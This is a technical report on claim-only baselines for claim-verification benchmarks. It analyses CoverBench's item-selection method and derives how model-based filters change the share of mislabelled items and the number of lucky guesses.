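# Claim-only baselines as a filter for benchmark items

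## Checking claims with and without their context

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a claim is right according to a particular source, such as a contract, a Wikipedia page or a table of company accounts. Researchers measure how well models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of items with stored answers. A claim-only baseline is a model that judges each claim without seeing the source. Researchers first used such baselines to find faults in whole datasets, and some have since used the baselines' wrong answers to decide which items a benchmark should keep.

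An invented item shows the parts. It starts with a small table:

| Year | Passengers on the Tarn Island ferry |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 41,200 |
| 2020 | 18,900 |
| 2021 | 26,300 |
| 2022 | 39,800 |

The sentence next to the table is "The ferry carried more passengers in 2021 and 2022 together than in 2019 and 2020 together." The stored answer, "supported", is correct because the ferry carried 66,100 passengers in 2021 and 2022 and 60,100 in 2019 and 2020.

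The sentence is the *claim*, a statement that can be true or false. The table is its *grounding context*, a term *CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) uses for any text, table or document the claim has to agree with. The *recorded label* is the stored answer, and the *true label* is the correct answer. The two are normally the same, but an annotator who made a mistake in the addition would have stored "not supported", and nothing in the dataset would reveal the mistake. *Label noise* is the share of items on which the two labels differ.

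A model that receives both the table and the claim can check the claim by adding up the passenger numbers. With only the claim, it might reason that ferry traffic collapsed in 2020 and then recovered, but 2019 was a normal year, so general knowledge does not settle which pair of years had the larger total. The same claim would be false if the ferry had carried 31,800 people in 2022. The verdict on a real claim can also depend on the evidence supplied. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a claim that the legal drinking age is 18, which is supported by evidence about the United Kingdom but refuted by evidence about the United States. In the paper's dataset, which is based on questions people typed into a search engine, 15% of the claims were supported by some Wikipedia sections and refuted by others.

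In practice, the two conditions differ by a few lines of prompt. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) gives a typical pair. One prompt contains the claim and tells the model to answer "based solely on your internal knowledge". The other adds the evidence and tells the model to use it together with that knowledge. Both require a one-word answer, "support" or "refute". Because the model isn't allowed to decline, it returns a verdict even when it has no grounds for one, and many of these verdicts will be right by chance because there are only two options.

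### The builder's problem

A benchmark cannot rank models that all score full marks on it, so its builder wants hard items. The obvious way to get them is to run current models on a large pool of items, with the context included, and keep the items they get wrong. This rule is a *full-input failure screen*, and the items it keeps are its *survivors*.

A model can disagree with the recorded label for two reasons. The item may be hard and the model added up the ferry passengers wrongly, or the annotator may have added them up wrongly while the model got the sum right. The screen keeps both kinds of item because it has no way to distinguish them. It also favours the second kind, because a model fails on a two-way item with a wrong label exactly when its own answer is correct. The likely result is *enrichment*, a larger share of mislabelled items among the survivors than in the original pool.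 Jacovi and colleagues expected some annotation errors in every dataset they drew on, and concluded that they could not simply collect models' mistakes.

To fix this, they ran the screen without the grounding context and kept the items that models got wrong. A model that has only the claim cannot work out the true label, so its disagreement with the recorded label should not be a sign of an annotation error. The screen removes items that the model got right without the context, whether through a lucky guess, a shortcut or having seen the material in training.

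A *claim-only failure* is an item on which the claim-only baseline disagrees with the recorded label. An item is *intractable* if nobody could infer its true label from the claim alone, so a model can only guess. The ferry item comes close to this, unlike a claim that Paris is the capital of France. A *claim-only route* is any way of reaching the recorded label without the context, whether through a tell-tale phrase in the claim, a memorised label, or knowledge of the facts. *Contamination* means that a model's training data included benchmark items or the facts that determine their labels. A *seed model* is one that the builder uses to make or select items, rather than one that the finished benchmark is meant to test.

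### Where the baseline came from

The practice of hiding half of the input developed in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The premise corresponds to the grounding context and the hypothesis to the claim. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, were inspired by a story-completion test on which a classifier had reached the best published score without using the story. They trained an ordinary inference network on the hypotheses alone, for ten datasets, and compared it with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label.

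The network, which saw only the hypothesis, beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. On SNLI, one of the most popular datasets in the field, with some 550,000 sentence pairs, it scored 69%, against 34% for the baseline. On another dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for systems given both sentences, 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues allowed that background knowledge about the world might be a legitimate way to judge a hypothesis, but they did not extend this to statistical quirks of the dataset.

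In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) got 67% on SNLI with an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only words and pairs of words. They then examined which words gave the labels away, and called the patterns they found annotation artifacts. Crowd workers had written the SNLI hypotheses by reading a photo caption and producing one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that was false. People doing this quickly fall into habits. To contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was *not* taking money for them, and "nobody" and "no" became strong signs of contradiction across the dataset. Sentences that followed from the caption tended to be short and to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may also have contributed,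 since their worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words were later among the best predictors that a sentence followed from its caption.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) applied the test to fact checking in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. They used FEVER, a set of about 185,000 claims that annotators had written from Wikipedia, each labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". They trained BERT, a language model, on the claims without any evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy against a majority baseline of 33.3%, only eight points behind a leading system that used evidence. Much of BERT's accuracy came from the wording of the claims. Annotators had often written false claims by negating true ones, so 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were labelled "refuted", as were 90% of those in the development data.

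Schuster and colleagues tested whether knowledge of the world could explain the result instead. They trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones, which carry no knowledge. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of its advantage over the majority baseline did not depend on outside knowledge, at least for a classifier of that size. They also built a small test set in which every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so that the claim alone predicts the label no better than chance. The leading system scored 81.8% on ordinary FEVER pairs and 58.7% on the new ones.

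*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a successor to FEVER with 87,026 claims that rest on Wikipedia sentences and tables. The team tracked which words went with which verdicts while annotators were still working, and later trained a claim-only BERT model, which scored 0.58 against a majority baseline of 0.56. They compared this with the FEVER result of about 0.62 against 0.33. The raw scores are similar, but the lead over the majority baseline fell from about 29 points to two, because 56% of FEVEROUS claims are supported and a model can score 0.56 by answering "supported" every time. The lead was nearly as small on the search-engine dataset of Thorne and colleagues, at 71.7% against 68.6% when they counted only supported and refuted claims.

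However, a benchmark that passes a claim-only check with one model may fail it with another. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five newer language models FEVEROUS claims without evidence, using a sample with roughly equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. With no training on the dataset, the models scored between 0.61 and 0.64, where guessing gives about 0.5. With the evidence, they scored between 0.76 and 0.82. The researchers attribute the claim-only scores to facts the models learned in training. Claim-only accuracy was higher on ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about the climate, at between 0.72 and 0.83. But the study's precision and recall figures imply that one of the two labels covers about 72% of those claims, so the weakest model did no better than if it had always given that label.

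Researchers still use claim-only baselines as a diagnostic. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) applied them to four fact-checking datasets and reported macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives a label) with recall (the share of items with that label that it finds). When there are two equally common labels, random guessing scores about 50 out of 100. A simple statistical classifier given only the words of the claim beat random guessing by 6.5 points on SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims, and by 26.7 points on ClimateCheck, which takes its claims from social media.

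Benchmark builders now also use the baseline to look for contamination. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose claims concern databases with 4.6 million records on average, far too many for any model to read at once, so a model has to write database queries to check a claim. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, the best of the 30 models tested, reached an accuracy of 0.827 with access to the database. Without access, its accuracy fell to 0.367, where chance is 0.333 because the three labels are equally common. Theologitis and colleagues inferred that models cannot solve the benchmark from memory, which is a fair reading of the average.

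The macro-F1 in the same test was 0.253. Choosing evenly at random among three balanced labels would give a macro-F1 of about 0.333. Always giving the same answer would also get a third of the items right, but the macro-F1 would be only 0.167, because two of the three labels would contribute nothing. The observed value is about halfway between, which suggests that gpt-5-mini gave some verdicts much more often than others. It may often have answered "not enough information", which would be sensible without the database.

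### From whole datasets to single items

All of these tests use only the baseline's average score, which they compare with chance or the majority label. Gururangan and colleagues had already gone further by separating out the SNLI test items that their classifier got wrong as a "hard" subset. CoverBench uses claim-only failures to help decide which items enter the benchmark. Filtering this way requires each answer to carry information about its own item, which an average near chance does not guarantee.

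A claim-only model could score 50% on 1,000 items, half of them supported and half refuted, for different reasons. It might guess at random on every item, in which case its 500 failures are a random half of the pool and no harder than the other half. It might always answer "refuted", in which case the failures are the 500 supported claims. Or it might have memorised 200 of the labels, be misled by the wording of another 200 claims and guess at random on the remaining 600. It would then also fail on 500 items, including all 200 claims with misleading wording and none of the 200 with memorised labels. The dataset passes the test in all three cases. Keeping the items the model fails on selects for something a builder might care about only in the third case, and even there 300 of the 500 kept items are just wrong random guesses.

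Constant answers do occur in practice. The network of Poliak and colleagues gave every item the same label on the four datasets where it failed to beat the majority baseline. Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, asked the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B about claims without showing it the data, and it answered "False" 89% of the time whether or not the claim was true. This was reassuring for their purpose, which was to check whether stored knowledge explained their system's results. But if a builder started with a balanced pool and kept only the claims this model got wrong, about 89% of the remaining claims would be true, because the filter would have selected them almost entirely by label rather than difficulty.

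## How CoverBench selected its items

CoverBench tests whether models can verify claims that require several steps of reasoning. It contains 733 claims, about 55% of them true, which are checked against texts averaging 3,500 tokens. Jacovi and colleagues released it in August 2024 and revised their paper that November. They converted items from nine existing datasets, generated false claims where a dataset had none, and used a claim-only baseline to help cut about 7,000 candidates to the final set.

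### From nine datasets to 7,000 candidates

CoverBench aimed to include claims that were hard for different reasons, such as long contexts, arithmetic over tables or specialist subject matter. Where a dataset came with information about its items, CoverBench used it to find the harder ones. FinQA, for example, records the calculation behind each answer, so CoverBench took only questions whose calculations had at least two steps.

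| Source dataset | Contexts | Share of CoverBench | Origin of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | Wikipedia text and tables | 16.5% | Already in the dataset |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of biomedical papers | 16.2% | Yes-or-no answers, some reversed |
| FinQA | Company financial reports | 16.0% | Model errors |
| TabFact | Wikipedia tables | 15.3% | Already in the dataset |
| ContractNLI | Non-disclosure agreements | 12.1% | Already in the dataset |
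| MultiHiertt | Long financial documents | 8.2% | Model errors |
| HybridQA | Wikipedia text and tables | 5.9% | Model errors |
| QRData | Large statistical tables | 5.5% | Model errors |
| TACT | Texts and tables on many subjects | 4.4% | Model errors |

Six of the nine datasets contain questions and answers rather than claims. Language models rewrote each question and its answer as a statement, and the builders checked the results and corrected the bad ones by hand. They also put most tables into one of three text formats, chosen at random, partly so that the items would differ from any copies in a model's training data.

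Five of the question datasets store only correct answers, which yield only true claims. To get false ones, the builders had GPT-4o, Gemma-1.1-7b and Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct answer the questions. They kept an answer as a false claim if its text did not exactly match the recorded answer and Mixtral also judged the two to be different. The builders expected real model mistakes to be hard for other models to spot. The published percentages imply that 125 of the final 733 claims came from this step, with 61 from Mixtral, 36 from GPT-4o and 28 from Gemma.

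CoverBench's pool includes false claims made from model answers that disagree with a dataset's recorded answer. This is close to selecting items that models get wrong when given the full input, which CoverBench rejected as a way to select items. Suppose a dataset asks how many passengers the Tarn Island ferry carried in 2021 and 2022 together, and the recorded answer is 65,100 instead of 66,100. A model that adds correctly gives 66,100, which enters the pool as a false claim, while 65,100 enters as a true one. Both are mislabelled, and a claim-only filter won't catch either, because it is meant to avoid favouring wrong labels, not to remove them.

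### Three goals and two rules

The builders cut the pool to about a tenth of its size, looking for the hardest items they could get without favouring mislabelled ones, items that models were unlikely to have memorised, and items that would show differences between models. The last goal matters in a small benchmark because an item that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank them.

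Jacovi and colleagues did not select items by whether models failed on the full input, because they were concerned that the labels of such items might be wrong. They cite a survey of annotation error detection, a field in which researchers often treat a model's disagreement with a label as a sign that the label is wrong. A benchmark builder who collects such disagreements as hard items is using much the same method to choose items that those researchers use to find labeling errors.

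CoverBench's builders looked for items that two models of similar ability, Mixtral and the smaller Starling-LM-7B-beta-ExPO, both got wrong when shown only the claim. This also helped avoid items the models had memorised, though strictly only for those two models. To extend the benefit to other models, the builders relied on most models learning from similar internet text, but they said they could not guarantee against contamination.

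Requiring both models to fail makes it less likely that a claim with telltale wording is kept because one model missed the cue. However, a lucky guess by either model is enough to remove a good item.

The builders also selected items on which models disagreed with each other. When two models give different answers to a two-way question, one is marked right and the other wrong, whatever the recorded label. Because this rule doesn't use the recorded label, it can't directly favour items with wrong labels, but it might do so indirectly if ambiguous claims divide annotators as well as models. The builders thought that selecting for disagreement also helped against memorisation, presumably because two models that had memorised an item would agree on it.

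It is unclear how the two rules were combined. If both models get an item wrong from the claim alone, they have given the same answer, so no item could satisfy both rules under the same conditions. Either the disagreements came from runs that included the context, or some of the 733 items were chosen by one rule and the rest by the other. In the second case, part of the benchmark never had to pass the claim-only test.

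### Scores on selected and random items

Jacovi and colleagues measured the effect of selection by testing seven models on the final set and on a random sample of the same size. The models reasoned step by step before answering and were scored by macro-F1.

| Model | Random sample | CoverBench | Fall | Part in the construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct | 59.6 | 49.0 | 10.6 | Wrote false claims, selected items |
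| Starling-LM-7B-beta-ExPO | 58.2 | 52.1 | 6.1 | Selected items |
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 48.5 | 46.1 | 2.4 | Wrote false claims |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 61.1 | 54.2 | 6.9 | None |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.8 | 62.1 | 6.7 | None |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.0 | 57.0 | 5.0 | None |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.8 | 54.5 | 3.3 | None |

Mixtral's score falls the most, but that is poor evidence that the items are hard in general. The builders chose items based on Mixtral's and Starling's own answers, which would have lowered those two scores even if other models found the items easy. The disagreement rule has an exact effect: if two models disagree on every item in a set, one of them is right each time, so their accuracies average 50%, even if both scored 60% on the whole pool. Mixtral and Starling average 50.6 on CoverBench, about what one would expect if the disagreements came from runs with the context, though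 macro-F1 is not quite the same as accuracy.

CoverBench flags the scores of all three seed models in the table as unreliable. Gemma was not used to select items, but some of the false claims are mistakes it made and may well repeat.

The four models that were not used in the construction give a fairer test. Their scores fell by 3.3 to 6.9 points, with an average of 5.5. Some of this could be chance. If macro-F1 varies between samples roughly as accuracy does, a model's scores on two random sets of 733 items would differ by more than five points about one time in twenty. The falls for Yi and Gemini 1.5 Pro are hard to explain by chance, while the fall for Qwen2 is borderline and the fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash is well within the range of chance. The four results are also not independent, because a random sample that happened to be easy would have raised every model's score.

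Even a real fall in scores may not be due to the claim-only rule, because the disagreement rule also helped select the items. Items that divide Mixtral and Starling are probably harder than average for a model like Yi. Testing on two more sets, each chosen by one rule alone, would have separated the effects, but the builders report no such comparison. They also do not say whether the random sample had the same mix of sources, and a set with more long financial documents could be harder without any filtering. A larger share of wrong labels would also tend to lower the scores of capable models, so a fall does not show that the filter avoided mislabeled items.

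### The negation cue in PubMedQA

The best evidence that the claim-only rule was useful comes from PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research. When the builders turned these questions into statements, claims containing a negation tended to be false. One PubMedQA item in CoverBench concerns whether government assistance may help people on low incomes use eye care services. Given this bias, a model could guess without reading the abstract that a statement saying such assistance does *not* help was false, and it would usually be right. The words "did not" predicted labels in FEVER in the same way.

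Claim-only selection can remove a cue such as negation if the cue affects the seed models' predictions. A model that tends to label negated claims false will be right about the false ones, which are then removed, and wrong about the true ones, which can stay. Jacovi and colleagues report that this step neutralised the problem.

CoverBench gives no figures, however, and the filter could have reversed the negation cue rather than removed it. If both seed models, shown only the claims, had judged each one by whether it contained a negation, their errors would all have been negated claims that are true and claims without a negation that are false. Negation would then predict true claims as well as it had predicted false ones. CoverBench contains about 119 PubMedQA items, so anyone could check by counting how many of the negated claims are true.

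The filter may have missed other cues. The classifiers that exposed the faults in SNLI and FEVER had learned from thousands of labelled examples, so they could pick up any wording that predicted the labels. The CoverBench paper describes no such training for Mixtral and Starling. Without it, a model responds only to cues it already associates with true or false claims, such as denials with false ones, and may miss cues specific to one dataset.

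### The manual check

The builders also inspected ten random items from each dataset by hand. They then dropped SciTab because too many of its labels were wrong, and REVEAL because the conversion had made it too easy. They found at most one wrong label in each of the nine remaining datasets.

Ten items are too few to measure label noise in a dataset. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the chance of finding none in ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and the chance of finding exactly one is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 32%. Together, that makes 91% after rounding. The same calculation for higher noise rates gives:

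| Share of wrong labels in the dataset | Chance of finding at most one in ten |
|---|---|
| 5% | 91% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 38% |

The builders' result is only about 1.2 times as likely at 5% label noise as at 10%, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates for any one dataset. Even a dataset with a fifth of its labels wrong would pass more than a third of the time.

The nine samples are more informative together than separately. If every dataset had 5% noise, all nine samples would pass 44% of the time, compared with 6% if every dataset had 10% noise. But the builders had already removed SciTab for its wrong labels, so the remaining datasets would look cleaner than an unselected group. The builders also don't report the total number of wrong labels, so the overall noise rate in the 90 items could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

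Testing whether the selection raised the share of wrong labels would require knowing that share for both the candidate pool and the selected items, and CoverBench's builders publish neither figure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, they would have needed to check about 435 items from each group. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) later re-examined a sample of CoverBench items in *Verifying the Verifiers* and found wrong labels.

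### Missing details of the claim-only runs

Jacovi and colleagues publish their prompts for converting questions, comparing answers and evaluating models, but not the one for the claim-only baseline. That prompt's wording could have made a large difference. In the evaluation prompt, they tell the model to answer "Incorrect" if the claim is wrong or "cannot be verified". If they had created the baseline prompt by deleting the evidence from this one, a model that followed it carefully would have answered "Incorrect" every time, and so failed on all the true claims in the pool and no others.

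The final set is not lopsided like that, so the builders may have used another prompt, or the models may not have followed the instruction. The builders may also have balanced the labels separately. In eight of the nine sources, true claims make up between 56% and 58% of the items, which is more uniform than the filter alone would probably produce.

CoverBench doesn't report the baseline's accuracy either, whereas Theologitis and colleagues gave a claim-only score for their database benchmark. An accuracy well above 50% on the candidates would have shown that the seed models were often getting the right label from the claim alone, while a figure near 50% would have left open whether they were guessing. A claim-only score on the final set, from a model that wasn't used to select it, would have helped to show whether any of the remaining items could still be labelled this way.

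Figures for the candidate pool would also help explain why Mixtral produced nearly half of the generated false claims in the final set, more than twice as many as Gemma. Gemma was the weaker model in the builders' tests, so it should have produced more wrong answers to choose from. Mixtral may have classified its own false claims as true when it didn't have the context. The filter would have tended to keep these items, because accepting a false claim counts as a claim-only failure. But the builders may also have taken more candidates from Mixtral.

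### Scores since 2024

CoverBench was hard for every model its builders tested in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, with 59.9 when it answered directly and 62.1 when it reasoned first. Most of the others scored between 43 and 55. The builders read scores below 50 as a sign that a model favours one answer. A model that called every claim correct would score about 35, although the paper gives 0, apparently by mistake.

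Newer models have scored much higher. Seo and colleagues tested 12 general-purpose models on 265 CoverBench items. On the original labels, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77.0 and its o1 scored 75.0, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.6 when the prompt included worked examples. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because the researchers first used a language model to discard claims that were unclear on their own. In a trial on 100 CoverBench items, this step removed 30. They also removed some duplicates they found in CoverBench and claims that closely copied their contexts.

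*CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) reports a score of 71.2 on the full benchmark, compared with 68.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best earlier result the paper cites. Its system splits each claim into simpler statements and uses Gemma3-27B to check each one against the supplied context. The system runs a compressed version of the model that needs only 17 GB of graphics memory.

Eldifrawi and colleagues also report scores as high as 85.8, but only after replacing the contexts with web search results and removing 73 items on which three models had all contradicted the recorded label. The same three models produced the new scores, so the removal alone would have raised the scores.

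## The arithmetic of label noise and lucky guesses

Jacovi and colleagues defend the claim-only rule in a few sentences and give no formula for its effect on label noise. The derivations below give one, with invented pools as examples. These calculations are original to this report, and only the figures credited to a named source are measurements.

### How a filter changes the share of wrong labels

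Suppose every claim in a pool is either supported or not, and a share η of the recorded labels is wrong. A model judges each claim, and its verdict matches the true label with probability a. For now, let a be the same on correctly labelled and mislabelled items.

On a correctly labelled item, the model disagrees with the recorded label when the model is mistaken, which has probability 1 − a. On a mislabelled item, the recorded label is the wrong one of the two, so the model disagrees with it when the model is right, which has probability a. If a builder keeps only the disagreements, then among the survivors

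odds of a wrong label = η/(1 − η) × a/(1 − a).

The first fraction is the odds in the original pool, and the second is the factor by which the filter multiplies those odds. If the builder requires k models to disagree with the recorded label, and the models' errors are independent given the true label, the factor becomes (a/(1 − a))ᵏ.

If 50 of 1,000 claims are mislabelled and a model is right 60% of the time, it would disagree with the recorded label on 30 of the mislabelled claims and 380 of the other 950. The filter keeps these 410 claims, of which 7.3% are mislabelled. Filtering them again with a second, independent model of the same accuracy leaves 18 mislabelled claims and 152 correctly labelled ones, which raises the mislabelled share to 10.6%.

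| Accuracy against the true label | Noise after one model | Pool kept | Noise after two models | Pool kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.4% | 59% | 2.3% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 50% | 5.0% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 7.3% | 41% | 10.6% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 10.9% | 32% | 22.3% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 32.1% | 14% | 81.0% | 5% |

CoverBench's argument depends on the row for 0.5. If the items are intractable, the model is guessing, and the noise stays at 5% however many models have to fail. But hiding the context doesn't guarantee that the model is guessing. A model that can work out 60% of the verdicts from the claims alone will raise the noise, and requiring a second failure will raise it further. If a dataset favours claims that run against common belief, a model could do worse than chance, which would lower the noise.

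With three or more labels, the formula changes because a model can disagree with a wrong label and still be wrong. Filtering with a model that guesses each label with equal probability still leaves the noise rate unchanged, because the model misses every recorded label equally often.

A full-input failure screen follows the same formula, usually with a much higher a. At 90% accuracy, screening with one model raises label noise from 5% to 32%, and screening with two independent models raises it to 81%. If the model were always right, only mislabelled items would remain.

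This also means that the screen Jacovi and colleagues avoided would have increased label noise only fairly mildly with the models they had. Mixtral and Starling scored 59.6 and 58.2 on the random sample with the context. If those macro-F1 scores are close to accuracies, and the two models' errors were independent, keeping only the items both models got wrong would have raised 5% noise to just under 10%. The claim-only rule therefore avoided at most five points of noise. A builder using a strong current model would gain far more from the rule, provided the model really was guessing without the context.

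The assumption of equal accuracy needs checking too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the identity θ = πc/f, which doesn't require that assumption. π is the noise rate in the pool, c is the share of mislabelled items that survive, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the noise rate among the survivors. In the earlier formula, c is aᵏ.

Guo measured these quantities for image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of photographs that other researchers had relabelled. The median classifier disagreed with only 53% of the wrong labels and repeated the other 47%, although it had a thousand labels to choose from. The classifiers had clearly picked up some of the annotators' mistakes. Noise still rose from 11.1% in the whole set to 61% among the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Whether a filter raises the proportion of mislabelled items therefore depends on how the model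 produces its answers, as well as on how many it gets right.

### What each claim-only route does to noise

Without the equal-accuracy assumption, the factor is the rate at which the model disagrees with the recorded label on mislabelled items, divided by the rate at which it disagrees on correctly labelled items. Models with almost the same claim-only score can have very different factors.

Suppose a model knows the facts behind 20% of the claims and guesses the rest. It gives the true label 60% of the time, so filtering with it raises label noise exactly as in the table. If a dataset labels "Paris is the capital of France" as false, a model that knows the fact will be marked wrong, and the filter will keep the item. The exception is when a claim's context contradicts common knowledge, as with the drinking-age claim from Thorne and colleagues. Outside knowledge can then lead the model away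 from the true label.

A second model has memorised the recorded labels of 20% of the items and guesses the rest. It repeats wrong labels as often as right ones, so the filter removes mislabelled and correctly labelled items at the same rate, and the share of wrong labels doesn't change.

The third model judges claims by how plausible they sound, and some annotators did the same. Imagine a claim that the Tarn Island ferry had regained all its 2019 traffic by 2022. The table shows 39,800 passengers in 2022 and 41,200 in 2019, so the claim is false, but a hurried annotator might see the rising numbers and mark it as supported. The model would also label it "supported" because a recovery is plausible, and the filter would remove the item because the two labels match. Suppose the model matches 60% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones, because many of the annotators' mistakes also came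 from judging by plausibility. The share of wrong labels then falls by about half.

| Route, in a pool of 1,000 with 50 wrong labels | Claim-only score | Correctly labelled survivors | Mislabelled survivors | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the facts | 59% | 380 | 30 | 7.3% |
| Memorised labels | 60% | 380 | 20 | 5.0% |
| Plausibility, shared with annotators | 61% | 380 | 10 | 2.6% |

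A builder who sees only the claim-only score can't tell these three cases apart, because the score is computed from the recorded labels and the cases differ in what happens when those labels are wrong. A shortcut in the wording can fall into any of the three. If claim writers used "did not" in false claims and an annotator later mislabelled one of them by accident, the cue still points to the true label, so the filter keeps the error. If the annotator relied on the same cue, the cue points to the recorded label, so the filter removes the item.

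Items with corrected labels can separate memory from knowledge. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) explains this for a task in which models pick the meaning of a word in a sentence. A model that had memorised the published labels would keep giving the old answer after a correction, so its accuracy on the corrected items should fall. The paper notes that this puts a limit only on how many of the published labels the model could have memorised, because a model could also have memorised the correct usage.

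Some evidence suggests that models repeat wrong labels. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for labelling errors in benchmarks for reward models, which score other models' answers. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that the audit detected, compared with 38% for its peers. Land considers this consistent with contamination or with tuning too closely to the benchmark. Used as a filter, that model would have removed about twice as many of these errors as the others. It would have looked like a good way to clean the dataset, though it may have caught the errors only because it had learned them.

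### Lucky and unlucky guesses

Label noise is one problem with filtering by a model's verdicts. Another is that a single verdict is weak evidence about an item. A model can guess an intractable claim correctly, and the filter then discards a good item. It can also misjudge a claim that has a claim-only route, and the filter then keeps an item it should remove. We call an item with such a route compromised.

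Suppose 30% of a pool is compromised, and the route gives the recorded label 90% of the time. The other 70% is intractable, so a model guesses and is right half the time. If one model has to fail, the filter keeps 38% of the pool, with 3% being compromised items and 35% intractable ones, so 7.9% of the survivors are compromised. If two independent models both have to fail, these shares fall to 0.3% and 17.5%. Only 1.7% of the survivors are then compromised, but the filter keeps only about 18% of the pool.

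The opposite rule discards an item only if every model, or every run of one model, gets it right. It discards fewer intractable items because of lucky guesses, but it keeps more compromised ones.

| Rule for keeping an item | Intractable items kept | Pool kept | Compromised share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| One model fails | 50% | 38% | 7.9% |
| Two models both fail | 25% | 18% | 1.7% |
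| At least one of two fails | 75% | 58% | 9.8% |
| At least one of four fails | 94% | 76% | 13.6% |
| Fewer than eight of ten runs are right | 95% | 68% | 3.1% |

Benchmark builders have used several of these rules. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that assist scientists, drops a multiple-choice question only if GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answer it correctly. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) sets aside questions that a model answered correctly from the answer options alone in all four training runs, because random guessing would do this on only 0.39% of four-option questions. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), which tests questions about images, excludes a question if at least three of four text-only models answer it correctly in most trials.

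Luck matters more when there are only two answers. Two guessers both miss a four-option question 56% of the time, but a true-or-false claim only 25% of the time. A rule that keeps only the items both guessers miss can therefore be acceptable for multiple choice but needlessly discard most of a claim-verification pool.

Lucky guesses are also a problem when the model sees the whole question. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, contributors could submit a question with an exact answer only if every model in the check got it wrong. They could still submit a multiple-choice question if one model got it right, "to account for potential lucky guesses".

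The last row of the table does much better than the others because it filters on accuracy over repeated runs instead of a single verdict. *CaptionQA* (2025) filtered image questions this way. It hid the image, asked Qwen2.5-72B each question ten times with the options reshuffled each time, and discarded the question if accuracy was more than slightly above chance. In the invented pool, discarding claims that a model gets right in at least eight of ten runs keeps 95% of the intractable items and only 7% of the compromised ones.

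That result holds only if the model guesses independently each time. A model that gives the same baseless verdict in all ten runs has in effect guessed once, and the repeats add no information. Shuffling the options helps with multiple-choice questions, because a model that tends to pick the first option will then give different answers. A claim has no options to shuffle, but a benchmark builder could rephrase it or swap the order of the two verdicts in the prompt.

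Jacovi and colleagues give one reason for their two-model rule that is hard to interpret. By requiring at least two models to be wrong, they write, "we reduce the possibility of discarding correctness via a random guess". Read literally, this means that the rule loses fewer good items to lucky guesses. With two models it loses more, because one model guessing at random would discard half of the intractable items and two would discard three quarters. The literal reading would work if "at least two" meant two out of a larger panel, since at least two of five guessers are wrong 81% of the time, but the paper names only two models for this step.

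They may instead have meant that a second model catches compromised items that the first happened to miss. The arithmetic supports this reading, since the compromised share falls from 7.9% to 1.7%. At the same rate, the rule would have left about 1,250 of CoverBench's 7,000 candidates, so the builders would still have had to drop about 500 more in other ways to reach 733.

Even on this reading, the second model's benefit depends on the route. The example assumes that the route leads to the recorded label, as memory does. Suppose instead that 5% of the labels are wrong and that the models can judge 3,000 of the 10,000 claims from knowledge of the facts, including 150 that are mislabelled. After two failures, about 28 of the 2,850 correctly labelled claims in this group remain, along with about 122 of the 150 mislabelled ones. The compromised share of all survivors is then 7.9% instead of 1.7%,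 and four in five of the compromised survivors have a wrong label. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% in the original pool to 11% among all survivors.

### Models that fail together

All the two-model figures so far assume independent errors. Models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share facts, misconceptions and habits of guessing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the effect. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

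p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

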